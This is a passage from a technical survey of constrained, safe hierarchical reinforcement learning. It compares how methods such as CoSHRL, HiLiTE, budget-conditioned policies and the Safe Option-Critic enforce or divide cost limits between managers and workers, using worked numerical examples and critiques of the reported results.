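If the options cannot keep to a budget, COBeTS has two weaker protections. During the search, a Lagrange multiplier steers the planner toward safer options, but it guarantees that the plan meets the limit only as the search grows without bound. While the robot is moving, a monitor can stop an option that is about to break the limit and trigger replanning, but by then the robot may be in a state with no safe plan left. Jamgochian and colleagues say the method's main limitations are that it needs feasible options and that people must write them.

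### Searching over possible splits

If the designer has a model of the whole task, a planner can look for a good way to split the budget before the robot moves. *Hierarchical Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Planning via Cost Budget Allocation* (Hong and Williams, 2022) does this for a robot escaping from a burning building with six rooms. The upper level decides which door or hallway to head for, and each trip between two such points is a separate planning problem on a grid. Each door is locked with probability 0.1, and a locked door forces a detour. The robot should get out as fast as possible while keeping its expected fire damage within a limit $\Delta$.

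The limit applies to the sum of each trip's expected damage multiplied by the probability that the robot makes the trip. If a detour has an expected damage of 5 and is needed only when one door is locked, which has a probability of 0.1, it uses 0.5 of the budget. A rarely used worker can therefore have a large allowance without reducing the others' allowances much.

There are infinitely many ways to divide the budget, so the algorithm works with ranges and narrows them by branch and bound:

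1. It starts with one box that contains every split under consideration. Each side of the box is the range of budgets for one trip.
2. It computes an optimistic bound for the box. It plans each trip separately, takes a lower bound on the travel time, and charges the trip only the smallest budget in its range. It then plans the upper level with these figures. No split in the box can lead to a faster escape than this bound.
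3. It computes a second bound from the actual times and damage of the plans it has found. If together they meet the limit, they form a usable plan, and the algorithm keeps the fastest one so far.
4. It splits the box with the lowest optimistic bound across its longest side and repeats steps 2 and 3 for both parts, until the best optimistic bound and the best usable plan are close enough.

The planner can be interrupted once it has a usable plan, and the optimistic bound shows how much faster the best plan could be. Hong and Williams prove that the two bounds converge if the planner computes the optimistic bound by solving each trip exactly. Exact solving can take too long, so their experiments used the coarsest approximation.

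A mathematical-programming solver that treats the building as a single grid of 18,644 states needed between 127 and 405 seconds to find the best plan for each of seven damage limits between 0.01 and 10. The hierarchical method found a usable plan in all seven cases after 22 to 39 seconds, which was at most 20% of the solver's time. These plans were at most 1.74% slower than the best one.

The gaps are small partly because the budget has little effect on this task. The best escape time was 145.71 at the tightest limit and 142.18 at the loosest, a difference of about 2.5%. At a limit of 8, the plan with the 1.74% gap took about 145.2, against an optimum of 142.68. The plan was safe, but it missed roughly four-fifths of the time that could have been saved relative to the tightest limit. Six seconds later, the method had cut the gap to 0.45%.

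The method also requires a known model and considers only deterministic policies. Each extra trip under the limit adds a dimension to the box, so the number of boxes can grow quickly. The planner must also recompute its bounds whenever a worker changes.

### Objections to giving workers budgets

Two research groups considered and rejected a learned version of this scheme, in which the manager issues a cost budget with each subgoal. Pankayaraj and Varakantham (2023), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Hard Exploration Problems*, give three reasons. Cost is usually continuous, so there are infinitely many pairs of subgoal and budget to learn about. A worker rewarded for approaching its subgoal may stop short of it to save cost. The total is also hard to divide without making the shares too strict or too loose.

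Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023), in *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, add a requirement for each level. The manager must choose budgets that stay within the total over repeated calls to the worker, and the worker must maximize reward for any budget it might receive. They argued that neither was achievable with existing results in constrained reinforcement learning. Both groups' methods, HiLiTE and CoSHRL respectively, therefore enforce the limit only in the manager.

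Work on dividing ordinary resources partly answers the first and third objections. In *Sequential Stochastic Combinatorial Optimization Using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Yu and colleagues (2025) train an upper level to decide how much of the remaining budget to spend at each time step, for example on recruiting people to spread a message through a social network. They note that an equal split leaves too little at critical times and too much at others. When both levels used Q-learning, a standard method that updates value estimates from other estimates, the values tended to diverge. They therefore train the upper level on the rewards collected over whole episodes, and they split the budget equally for the first half of training.

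In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (Wang, Wang and Pajarinen, 2026), the manager first searches over a finite set of learned subgoals. A second policy then picks a budget for the chosen subgoal, up to the amount that remains. This avoids searching over every pair of subgoal and budget. Making the budget depend on the subgoal raised the average reward in a route-planning task from 17.0 to 22.8. In a social-network task, the gain from 309.5 to 314.7 was small relative to the variation between training runs.

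In these problems the budget caps the number of actions, so the lower level can stop exactly when the budget runs out. Similarly, the upper level of the maintenance planner in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Multi-Year Asset Management Under Budget Constraints* (2025) sets a fraction of the budget, and the lower level selects repairs that fit, which guarantees that spending stays within the annual and lifetime limits. A safety cost is harder to control, since a robot may learn that it has slipped onto the stairs only after incurring the cost.

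### Workers that take the budget as an input

Research on single-level policies had begun to address the worker's side of the problem before these objections appeared. In *Budgeted Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Space* (2019), Carrara, Laroche and colleagues train one policy for a whole range of budgets. The policy takes the current budget as an input and outputs an action and the budget for the next step. If the budget falls between the expected costs of two suitable choices, the policy picks one at random, with probabilities that make the average cost equal to the budget. They prove that their update is not a contraction, meaning that it does not always bring two different value estimates closer together, so the usual argument for convergence fails. The update still converged in their experiments.

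*Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents another policy that adapts to cost limits not used in its training. Such policies can still fail outside the range of their data. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a simple policy that imitates recorded behavior and receives the cost limit as an extra input. When the limit exceeded the highest cost in the data, the policy's cost rose sharply in one task, and its reward fell in others. The paper's main method kept its cost under the limit.

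A manager that passes on unspent budget can easily produce such unfamiliar inputs. With $\gamma = 0.9$, twenty steps without cost turn a budget of 3 into almost 25. If no step can cost more than 1, the total discounted future cost is at most $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$, so the designer can cap the input at 10 without making the constraint stricter. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) uses this maximum as the upper limit for the budgets sampled in training.

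They also address the problem of random outcomes. Let $V_C^*(s)$ be the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q_C^*(s,a)$ the lowest after taking action $a$ there. Their policy may choose only actions with $Q_C^*(s,a)$ no greater than the budget $\delta$. If the budget follows the exact update, an unlucky transition can lead to a state where no action qualifies. They therefore use a different update, which they call soft budget-tracking:

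$$\delta' = V_C^*(s') + \frac{\delta - Q_C^*(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

The soft update sets the new budget to the minimum future cost from the state reached, plus the slack the policy had before. Suppose the budget is 3, without discounting, and an action with zero cost leads with equal probability to a clear corridor with a minimum future cost of 0 or to a blocked one with a minimum of 4. The exact update leaves 3 in both cases, which is not enough in the blocked corridor. In the soft update, the expected minimum is 2 and the slack is $3 - 2 = 1$, so the new budgets are 1 and 5, which still average 3.

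Brahmanage and Kumar prove that a policy restricted in this way always has a permitted action and that its expected total cost stays within the original limit, provided the limit was achievable. However, an unlucky run receives a larger budget, so single episodes can exceed the limit. The rule may also exclude some policies that meet the limit. With learned estimates of $V_C^*$ and $Q_C^*$, and costs scaled so that the limit is 1, the method had an average cost of 0.57 over 21 robot-navigation and movement tasks and 0.67 over another eight. The Constrained Decision Transformer slightly exceeded the limit on average, at 1.06 and 1.04, but earned more reward.

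This does not resolve the objection that a worker may save cost by missing its subgoal. A robot that parks in a safe place often has a minimum future cost of zero, so a low $V_C^*$ does not show that it can reach the next waypoint within budget. To show that, the designer would have to compute the minimum over only the policies that reach the waypoint, and the manager would need this figure before assigning a budget.

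Training one worker for many budgets can also hide violations if the constraint applies only to the average across budgets. Suppose half the training episodes have a budget of 2 and half a budget of 10. A worker that always uses 5 meets the average limit of 6 but exceeds the smaller budget every time. Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026) point out this problem in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*. Two of the eleven training rewards they compare use a separate learned penalty weight for each budget. Their agents are language models that receive the total and remaining budget as text at every turn. The budgets limit text length, steps or calls to other software. Penalties for exceeding the budget made the agents succeed within budget more often, including at budgets absent from training. However, the agents have no separate manager, and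 their budgets cover computing resources, not safety violations.

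## Constraints enforced only by the manager

A designer can also avoid splitting the budget by leaving the whole limit with the manager, which predicts the cost of each trip and rejects plans whose total is too high. CoSHRL and HiLiTE both take this approach. CoSHRL's worker ignores cost, while HiLiTE's workers are trained to maximize a value that cost reduces, though they have no cost limit.

### CoSHRL: a route search with a cost check

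Lu and colleagues published Constrained Search with Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning (CoSHRL) in March 2024. They tested it in mazes that contain walls, which the agent cannot pass, and hazards, which it can cross at a cost. The method works as follows:

1. The worker learns to travel between nearby points. It loses one point of reward per step, so it takes the shortest way around the walls, even if that leads through a hazard.
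2. A neural network learns how much cost the worker incurs between any two nearby points. It outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of possible totals.
3. The manager grows a tree of waypoints from the starting point. It samples a new point near the tree and connects it to the nearby waypoint that gives the shortest path from the start, provided that the connection passes a cost check. It also reroutes existing waypoints through the new one where this is shorter and passes the check.
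4. When the search ends, the worker follows the waypoints of the best path found to the goal.

For the cost check, the manager combines the cost distributions of all legs from the start to the new waypoint and computes the CVaR of the total. If the result is above the limit $K$, it rejects the connection. Combining two distributions requires a convolution, which adds up the probabilities of all the ways to reach each total:

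$$P(X+Y=k)=\sum_j P(X=j)\,P(Y=k-j)$$

If each of two legs independently costs 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise nothing, the total is 0 with probability 0.81, 10 with probability 0.18 and 20 with probability 0.01. The worst 10% of outcomes consist of the 1% that cost 20 and another 9% that cost 10, so the CVaR is 11. Each leg on its own has a CVaR of 10, so a manager that added these figures would get 20 and, with a limit of 12, reject a route that meets the constraint.

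The formula is correct only if the costs of the two legs are independent. If a wet floor makes both legs cost 10 on the same days, the total is 20 with probability 0.1, and the true CVaR is 20. The convolution still gives 11, so the manager would accept a route that violates the limit.

The worker trains without the limit, so the designer can change the limit without retraining. The search finishes before the agent moves, so the rest of the route stays the same even if the first leg uses more of the limit than expected.

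The tree also stores only one path to each waypoint, so a search with a limited number of samples can miss a good route. Suppose a junction can be reached in 10 steps at a cost of 8 or in 14 steps at no cost, and the rest of the trip costs 5. With a cost limit of 10, only the longer path keeps the whole trip within the limit, but the tree stores the shorter one.

### How well CoSHRL kept to its limits

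In the first test with hazards, each step in a hazard had a cost of 1. The agent exceeded the cost limit in 4% of runs when the limit was 4, and in 6% of runs when it was 7 or 10. It reached the goal nearly every time. Two constrained learning methods without a hierarchy almost never reached it, so they are a weak comparison for safety. Lu and colleagues suggest that a higher limit allows longer stretches inside the hazards, where errors in the predicted cost can grow.

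The results were similar in a maze where the agent saw only first-person images. With limits of 0, 4 and 8, it exceeded the limit in 2%, 4% and 5% of runs.

In a harder test, each hazard step had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2, all equally likely. The limit on average cost was always 10, with the average taken over the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of outcomes. The baseline, Search on the Replay Buffer (SORB), also plans waypoints for a learned worker but ignores cost.

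| Manager | Average cost of the worst 90% | Worst 50% | Worst 10% | Runs over 10 | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoSHRL, limit on worst 90% | 8.47 | 10.20 | 14.67 | 16% | 47.83 |
| CoSHRL, limit on worst 50% | 7.31 | 9.20 | 13.22 | 11% | 48.58 |
| CoSHRL, limit on worst 10% | 7.06 | 8.86 | 12.11 | 7% | 48.60 |
| SORB, no limit | 8.97 | 11.54 | 15.14 | 30.5% | 52.98 |

The first two settings stayed within their limits, at 8.47 and 9.20. The strictest setting reached 12.11, about a fifth over its target of 10, although it had the fewest runs over the limit. Lu and colleagues attribute the excess to the learned distribution, which allows only a fixed set of values and cuts off the long tail of rare high costs.

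The measured figure may also exceed the limit because it pools runs with different starting points and goals, while the manager applies the limit to each route separately. Suppose half the runs take a route that always costs 10, and half take one that costs 20 with probability 0.05 and otherwise nothing. Each route has a CVaR of 10 over its worst 10% of runs. In the pooled runs, the worst 10% consist of 2.5% that cost 20 and 7.5% that cost 10, for an average of 12.5. The measured excess therefore does not prove that any single route broke its limit. With 100 runs per setting, the measured figure is also an average over only about ten runs.

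Lu and colleagues prove that the search is asymptotically optimal. As the number of sampled points grows, the reward of the best path found approaches the highest reward possible within the cost limit $K$, and the path's cost is at most $K$ whenever the search stops. The theorem uses the cost computed from the learned distributions, which the search receives as an input. If the network predicts a cost of 9 for a route whose true cost is 12, the search can accept that route under a limit of 10. The runs that exceeded the limits therefore do not contradict the theorem, because it rules out only errors by the search.

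### HiLiTE: cost so far plus cost to come

Hierarchically Limited consTraint Enforcement (HiLiTE), from 2023, has a learned manager that chooses among a small set of subgoals. Its cost check comes from *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020), where Satija, Amortila and Pineau developed it for policies without a hierarchy. They wanted to turn a limit on the cost of a whole episode into a check that needs only the current state.

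At any time $t$, the cost of an episode is the cost up to and including $t$, plus the cost from $t$ onward, minus the cost at $t$, which the first two terms both contain:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T}c(s_k)=\sum_{k=0}^{t}c(s_k)+\sum_{k=t}^{T}c(s_k)-c(s_t)$$

An ordinary value function $V_C(s)$ estimates the cost to come. A backward value function $\overleftarrow{V}_C(s)$ estimates the average cost the agent has incurred by the time it reaches $s$. Replacing the two sums with these estimates gives the check:

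$$\overleftarrow{V}_C(s)+V_C(s)-c(s)\le C \quad\text{for every state } s$$

The agent can learn the backward estimate from ordinary experience. After each step, it moves the estimate for the new state toward that state's cost plus the estimate for the previous state. Satija and colleagues prove that this is valid if the process settles into a stable long-run pattern under every policy. They acknowledge a gap between this assumption and their experiments.

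With this check, the policy doesn't need to track its past costs, but the check uses an average in place of the actual cost so far. Suppose the delivery robot arrives at a junction having incurred a cost of 0 or 20, with equal probability, and the next stretch costs 15. The backward estimate is 10, so the expected total of 25 meets a limit of 25, but in half the runs the total is 35. A planner that tracks the remaining budget, such as COBeTS, could choose another route when the robot arrives with a cost of 20.

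The guarantee for the learning process also requires very small policy updates. If the current policy meets the limit, the next one will too, provided that in every state the action probabilities shift by no more than

$$\frac{C-V_C(s_0)}{2\,c_{\max}T^2}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step, $T$ the maximum episode length, and the shift is half the sum of the absolute changes. In the gridworld that Satija and colleagues used, the limit was 20, the highest step cost 10 and the maximum length 200 steps. Even a policy with no expected cost could therefore shift by only 0.0025 percentage points per update, and a policy exactly at the limit could not change at all. Their agents started from random policies and sometimes exceeded the limit early in training. In one task, some runs never returned to a safe policy.

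Pankayaraj and Varakantham apply the check to the manager by replacing the cost of a single step with the worker's expected cost for the chosen subgoal, $V^{\text{worker}}_C(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\overleftarrow{V}^{\text{manager}}_C(s)+V^{\text{manager}}_C(s)-V^{\text{worker}}_C(s)\Big]\le C$$

If three successive trips cost 5, 8 and 4, then at the second decision the cost so far is 13 and the cost to come is 12. Both include the current trip, so subtracting its cost of 8 from their sum gives the correct total of 17. The inequality averages over the states in which the manager makes decisions, so it is weaker than the original requirement, which must hold in every state.

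Pankayaraj and Varakantham prove that the manager can also learn its backward estimate from ordinary experience. The proof assumes that every worker finishes in a limited time and that the workers' starting states come from a fixed mixture over all possible managers. They conclude that the earlier safety guarantees carry over. But those guarantees depend on policy changes being small, and in a hierarchy a change in a worker alters the manager's costs even if the manager's policy stays the same.

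HiLiTE's cost estimates also depend on the manager's choices, because a new route to a junction changes the average cost accumulated by that point. CoSHRL's estimate for a single leg and the option-safety estimate used by Ascari and colleagues do not depend on those choices.

### Why HiLiTE's workers also avoid cost

The limit applies only to the manager, but each HiLiTE worker maximizes

$$Q_L(s,a)-\lambda\,Q_L^C(s,a)$$

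where $Q_L$ is the expected reward for reaching the subgoal, $Q_L^C$ the expected future cost and $\lambda$ a weight on cost. The worker therefore has a reason to go around a hazard even though nothing forbids it to go through. The manager then has cheaper trips to choose from, so its check does not have to provide all the safety.

The reward $Q_L$ is positive only when the worker reaches the subgoal. The usual reward for closeness to the subgoal would work badly with a cost limit, because it can reward the worker for stopping short. Suppose the subgoal is ten cells away and a pit with a cost of 10 fills the ninth cell. A worker that earns one point per cell of progress and has a cost limit of 5 does best to stop after eight cells, where it meets the limit and has eight of the ten points. Under $Q_L$, it would earn nothing for stopping there.

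This does not remove the problem entirely. If arriving earns a reward of 100 and the trip incurs a cost of 10, a value of $\lambda$ above 10 makes staying put better than going. In *Safe Multi-Agent Navigation guided by Goal-Conditioned Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Feng, Parimi and Williams (2025) similarly warn that if the cost limit in the worker's training is too low, the worker concentrates on reducing cost instead of reaching its goals.

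Pankayaraj and Varakantham compared HiLiTE with an unconstrained hierarchy and two constrained methods without a hierarchy. One of these methods used backward value functions, and the other used a different set of state-based limits known as the Lyapunov approach. Each step into a pit or puddle incurred a cost of 10.

- In Four Rooms, a short route to the goal led through many pits, and the limit was 30. Neither constrained baseline met it. HiLiTE found a long detour and earned as much reward as the unconstrained hierarchy.
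- In Grid, the agent earned 5,000 for reaching the goal with a key and 1,000 without it. The limits were 60 and 90, and the manager had three or seven subgoals. Both constrained baselines met the limits but earned much less reward than HiLiTE, which was comfortably within the limits and earned almost as much as the unconstrained hierarchy.
- In Puddle, the agent moved through a continuous space. The backward-value baseline failed to reach the goal. The Lyapunov baseline first earned reward while violating the limit, and later met the limit but stopped reaching the goal. HiLiTE earned more reward and, according to the paper's text, stayed below a limit of 20, although the title of the plot gives the limit as 30.

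These results support the claim that a hierarchy helps constrained agents find distant goals, but they do not isolate the effect of the manager's check. None of the baselines combines cost-averse workers with an unconstrained manager, and such a hierarchy might have met some of the limits without the check.

The results are also averages. In an example from *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026), a policy has no cost in 90 of 100 episodes and a cost of 100 in the other 10, yet it meets an average cost limit of 25. HiLiTE's constraint allows such a policy, while CoSHRL's constraint, if applied to the worst 10% of outcomes, would reject a route with this cost distribution.

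### When the predictions do not match the workers

Both managers can keep the system within its limit only if their predictions are accurate for the workers that will carry out the plan. Suppose the delivery robot has a cost limit of 10. The route through the lobby has three legs with a predicted cost of 3 each, and a slower route through the service corridor has a predicted total cost of 2. The manager chooses the lobby because it is faster and its predicted total of 9 is within the limit. An engineer then retrains the worker to drive faster, which raises the cost of each lobby leg to 4. If nobody updates the predictions, the manager still computes a total of 9 and chooses the lobby, but the average cost of a delivery is now 12.

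With new predictions, the same manager would switch to the corridor, as long as the faster worker's cost there were still low. If the new worker's cost were above 10 on every route, even a manager with accurate predictions could only decide not to send the robot.

Errors of this kind add up over the route, so an underestimate of 1 per leg becomes 10 over ten legs. If the designer knows that the expected cost of each leg is at most $e$ higher than predicted, the manager can plan an $n$-leg route against a limit of $C-ne$ instead of $C$. This keeps the expected cost within the original limit but rules out some acceptable routes.

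The planner by Feng and colleagues has this type of mismatch by design. They first train a worker without a constraint and use its value functions to predict the distance and cost between pairs of points. The planner removes every connection whose predicted cost is above a threshold. But the worker that follows the waypoints is a second version, which they fine-tune to avoid cost. Its actual costs should usually be lower than predicted, so the mismatch probably makes the planner too cautious, though this may not hold for every leg. On the hardest single-robot problems in a simple 2D map, the second worker averaged a cost of 4.19 without the planner, compared with 3.98 for the first, but the costs varied so much between problems that the difference may be due to chance.

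The threshold also limits only the individual legs, not the total, so a route with many permitted legs can still be expensive. In one of four simulated indoor scenes, the average costs for a single robot were:

| Method | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| First worker, no planner | 4.98 | 13.41 |
| First worker, planner ignores cost | 5.15 | 12.35 |
| Cost-averse worker, no planner | 4.77 | 10.43 |
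| Cost-averse worker, planner removes costly legs | 3.35 | 9.62 |

On the medium problems, most of the reduction appeared only with the planner, while on the hard ones the cost-averse worker alone produced most of it. Feng and colleagues did not test the planner's cost threshold with the first worker, so they did not measure the effect of a constraint enforced only by the planner.

A follow-up, *Risk-Bounded Multi-Agent Visual Navigation via Iterative Risk Allocation* (Parimi and Williams, 2025), builds the planner's map from the fine-tuned worker's own predictions, which removes the mismatch. It also replaces the threshold for each leg with one budget for the total risk across all robots. For each robot, the search keeps a path to a waypoint unless another path there is at least as short and at least as safe, so it avoids CoSHRL's problem with the junction.

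When a robot has no route within its share of the budget, the planner moves budget from other robots or changes a risk penalty common to all of them. In the ablation, the planner never found a valid plan with fixed equal shares, but it usually found one with adjustable shares, except near the tightest budgets. The experiments do not show that the robots' actual costs stayed within the budget, because the reported risk is the sum of the predicted risks along the planned routes. Parimi and Williams acknowledge that the budget constrains this predicted total, which is a proxy for actual safety.

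A simple way to keep predictions current is to stop changing the workers. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, describes learning the components separately as a straightforward response when each level's training changes the other's task. CoSHRL does this by finishing the worker's training before the search begins. In *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026), the worker has no learnable parameters, so the manager's transition probabilities and rewards stay the same throughout the manager's training. A fixed worker's costs can still change after deployment if the floor, load or wheels change.

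If the worker must keep learning, the manager's stored experience becomes outdated, and the standard corrections do not fully solve this for safety costs. According to *Hierarchical Time-aware Bootstrapping for Off-Policy Subgoal Value Learning* (2026), one correction requires that the manager's reward not depend on the path the worker took. A safety cost normally does depend on that path. Another correction replaces the recorded subgoal with one that better explains the worker's old actions under its current policy. The manager then gets no direct information about the subgoal it originally chose, even though it may need to predict that subgoal's cost.

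CoSHRL's predictions for a leg also assume that the worker starts at the waypoint, but a real robot may arrive slightly to one side or at an unexpected speed. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) reduces this problem by running the trained workers in sequence and starting each one from the states where the previous one stopped. In one of its examples, a drone can fly to its target through either of two rooms, and a planner chooses the sequence of workers with the lowest risk of coming close to an obstacle.

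Shabadi and Alur define the loss of a sequence as its worst single loss, not the sum. The workers' risks can then be added, which is simpler than convolution. If the first worker exceeds a given loss with probability at most 2% and the second with probability at most 3%, the chance that either exceeds it is at most 5%, even if their failures are not independent. The planner searches for the best way to divide the permitted risk among the workers. Shabadi and Alur need independence only to prove that the result is close to optimal.

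The method minimizes risk rather than enforcing a fixed limit, and it does not apply directly to costs that accumulate, such as battery use. Its estimates are also specific to the sampled workers and starting conditions, so retraining a worker requires resampling every sequence that contains it.

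## Training each worker to avoid risk: the Safe Option-Critic

In CoSHRL and HiLiTE, the manager enforces the limit. Another approach is to train every worker to avoid risk and let the manager pick the option with the highest expected reward. *Safe Option-Critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2018) applies this approach to options that the agent learns from its own experience.

Their method extends the option-critic architecture, which Bacon, Harb and Precup introduced in 2017. The designer of an option-critic agent chooses the number of options, and the agent learns each option's policy and stopping rule from reward. A component called the critic estimates $Q(s,o)$, the expected future reward in state $s$ while option $o$ is running, and $V(s)$, the expected future reward when the manager is about to choose a new option. Arriving in state $s'$ under option $o$ is then worth

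$$U(s',o) = \big(1-\beta_o(s')\big)\,Q(s',o) + \beta_o(s')\,V(s')$$

because the option either continues or stops there. Taking action $a$ is worth $Q_U(s,o,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(s',o)$. Training makes actions with a higher $Q_U$ more likely. It also makes an option less likely to stop where continuing is worth more than a new choice, and more likely to stop where it is worth less.

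### A penalty on unpredictable outcomes

After each step, the agent can compare the value it expected with what it got. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

$$\delta = R + \gamma\,U(s',o) - Q_U(s,o,a)$$

where $R$ is the reward received. If the critic expected 40, and the step pays 5 and leads to a state worth 38, the error without discounting is 3. Once the critic is accurate, these errors average zero, but single errors stay large wherever outcomes are random. Jain and colleagues define the controllability of a state and option as the negative of the expected squared error:

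$$C(s,o) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_o}\big[\delta^2\big]$$

A perfectly predictable state has a controllability of zero, the highest possible value. The agent maximizes

$$J = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,o_0) + \psi\, C(s_0,o_0)\,\big]$$

where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the first state and option of the episode, and the weight $\psi$ sets the price of unpredictability. With $\psi = 0$, the method is the ordinary option-critic.

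The penalty changes the update of the worker's policy. For policy parameters $\theta$, the gradient becomes

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} = \frac{\partial Q(s_0,o_0)}{\partial\theta} - \psi\sum_a \frac{\partial \pi_{o_0}(a\mid s_0)}{\partial\theta}\,\delta^2(s_0,o_0,a)$$

so actions with large squared errors become less likely. The update of the stopping rule stays the same. In the derivation, $\delta$ contains an average over the possible next states, and a change in the stopping rule alters this average and $Q_U$ by the same amount, so the two effects cancel.

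The algorithm itself uses only the next state that the agent actually reached, so the cancellation is no longer exact. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to one of two doorways. If the option continues, both are worth 10. If it stops, the manager can pick a better option in the second doorway, which is then worth 20. Without discounting, continuing gives errors of zero, while stopping raises the average value to 15 and gives errors of −5 and 5. The stopping rule therefore affects how predictable the outcome is, but the method never adjusts the rule to make the outcome more predictable.

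### What the manager is allowed to ignore

Jain and colleagues justify leaving the stopping rule unchanged by assuming that the worker's policy accounts for each option's safety, so the next option can be chosen on expected reward alone. The journal version, *Safe option-critic* (Jain, Khetarpal and Precup, 2021), makes the stronger argument that a hierarchy is automatically safe if every part of it respects the safety conditions.

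Making each worker safe would make the whole agent safe only if a run is safe whenever each worker's part of it is safe. This holds for a ban on unsafe states, but not for a limit on total cost or on the overall chance of a violation. Each worker would also have to be safe from every state where the manager might start it, including those where other workers stop. Jain and colleagues let every worker start anywhere, so each would have to be safe everywhere. Their plots show that each trained worker avoids the danger in only part of the map, and that the combined policy behaves more sensibly than any single worker. The manager's choices therefore contribute to the result, although its training does not reward safe choices.

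Safety would also have to be a requirement on each worker, whereas the penalty only trades predictability against reward. Suppose the delivery robot's lobby option has an expected reward of 10 and a variance of 100, and its corridor option has an expected reward of 9 and no variance. With $\psi = 0.1$, the lobby is worth $10 - 0.1 \times 100 = 0$ after the penalty and the corridor is still worth 9, so the robot should take the corridor. But the manager compares only the expected rewards and chooses the lobby. The lobby's worker may already be crossing it as predictably as possible, and it cannot send the robot through the corridor instead.

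### Four Rooms, CartPole and the puddle

The first experiment used a four-room gridworld with a patch of slippery "frozen" states in one hallway. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 50, and normal states gave none. Frozen states gave a random reward between −15 and 15, which averages zero, so an agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to avoid them. One move in five was random. With four options and $\psi = 0.05$, returns across 200 separately trained agents varied less than with the ordinary option-critic. In tests, the ordinary option-critic used the frozen hallway about as often as the clear one, while the safe version favored the clear one.

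The size of the penalty explains why the agent benefits from a detour. Rewards spread evenly between −15 and 15 have a variance of 75, so a step onto the patch at the start of an episode has a penalty of $0.05 \times 75 = 3.75$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, taking eight extra steps to a nearby goal reduces its value by about the same amount. In the journal version, the frozen rewards follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 15, and the best weight is 0.1. The penalty is then 22.5, six times as large, and equivalent to a detour of about 60 steps. The journal version therefore gives the agent a much stronger incentive to avoid the patch, but it also isolates the effect of $\psi$ better. Jain and colleagues varied $\psi$ with all other settings fixed, whereas the 2018 comparison also used different learning rates for the two agents.

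In CartPole, the agent gets 1 point for each time step it keeps a pole upright on a cart. With a weight of 0.25, it learned faster and its returns varied less over 50 trials. But the task has no risky region and its reward is constant, so large errors probably reflect an inaccurate critic more than danger. The journal version replaces CartPole with a continuous square that has a puddle in the middle. Rewards in the puddle average zero with a standard deviation of 8, and reaching the goal in the corner gives a reward of 50. With two options and $\psi = 0.015$, the agent entered the puddle less often, and its returns again varied less between trials.

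### Atari scores

For three Atari games, Jain and colleagues added the penalty to A2OC, a version of the option-critic that uses a deep neural network and already penalizes the agent for switching options. They trained each agent on 80 million frames and then tested it on 100 games. Each cell gives the mean score, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Weight $\psi$ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q\*Bert |
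|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary A2OC) | 2285 (757) | 761 (204) | 16,881 (6,107) |
| 0.05 | 2481 (909) | 569 (159) | 17,642 (3,347) |
| 0.10 | 2711 (599) | 925 (212) | 14,490 (5,962) |
| 0.15 | 2056 (468) | 781 (169) | 1,478 (962) |
| 0.25 | 2290 (855) | 459 (108) | 298 (134) |

In MsPacman, a weight of 0.10 raised the score by 19% and reduced the spread by 21%. The same weight raised the Amidar score by 22% with slightly more spread. The best result in Q\*Bert was a 5% gain at a weight of 0.05. That gain is only about one standard error, but the spread fell by almost half. No single weight raised the score in all three games. A weight of 0.05 lowered the Amidar score by a quarter, and a weight of 0.10 lowered the Q\*Bert score by a seventh.

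At a weight of 0.15, the Q\*Bert score collapsed to 9% of the baseline, and at 0.25 to less than 2%. Jain and colleagues attribute the poor results at high weights to excessive caution, which stops the agent from exploring. The collapsed agent also has the smallest absolute spread in the column. An agent that consistently fails within seconds has low variance, so a penalty on variance alone does not separate it from a careful agent.

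The journal version reports the same scores but describes them as averages over five training runs, while the 2018 version mentions only the 100 test games. Averaging over runs matters because two training runs with identical settings can produce quite different agents. The 2018 version says the safe agents learned better at suitable weights, but the journal version reports a clear improvement during training only in Amidar, with a marginal one in MsPacman and none in Q\*Bert. The journal version also describes recorded games in which the safe MsPacman agent ate more of the power pellets that make the ghosts flee, and survived longer. Neither version counts safety violations in Atari, so the scores show that the safe agents played better but not whether they had fewer accidents.

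### Low variance is not low harm

A state that always gives a reward of −15 counts as controllable, because the critic learns to expect the loss, the error falls to zero, and the penalty disappears. The negative reward still discourages the agent, but only as much as it would without the safety term. If the harm appears in a separate cost signal, as in a CMDP, neither the reward nor the safety term includes it. Conversely, a state that gives a reward of 0 or 30 with equal probability has a variance of 225, the same as the journal's frozen states, though it never causes harm.

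The objective also has no limit that the agent must respect. In the journal version, Jain and colleagues say that one could bound controllability, but that this would require assumptions about the environment or a value from the user. They preferred to keep the method general.

The penalty also covers only the first state and option of each episode. Suppose the robot starts three moves from a frozen state with a variance of 225, so that only its third step has a random reward. The first step is predictable, so its penalty is zero if the critic is accurate. Jain and colleagues argue that the first error still reflects unexpected rewards later in the episode, because the value estimates shift as new rewards arrive. This effect fades as the estimates settle. Random starting positions are a more likely reason for the good results in Four Rooms and the puddle world. Over many episodes, almost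 every state is a starting state, so the penalty also covers the states next to the danger. It would not cover them for a robot that always starts from the same charging station.

### Penalizing the whole return

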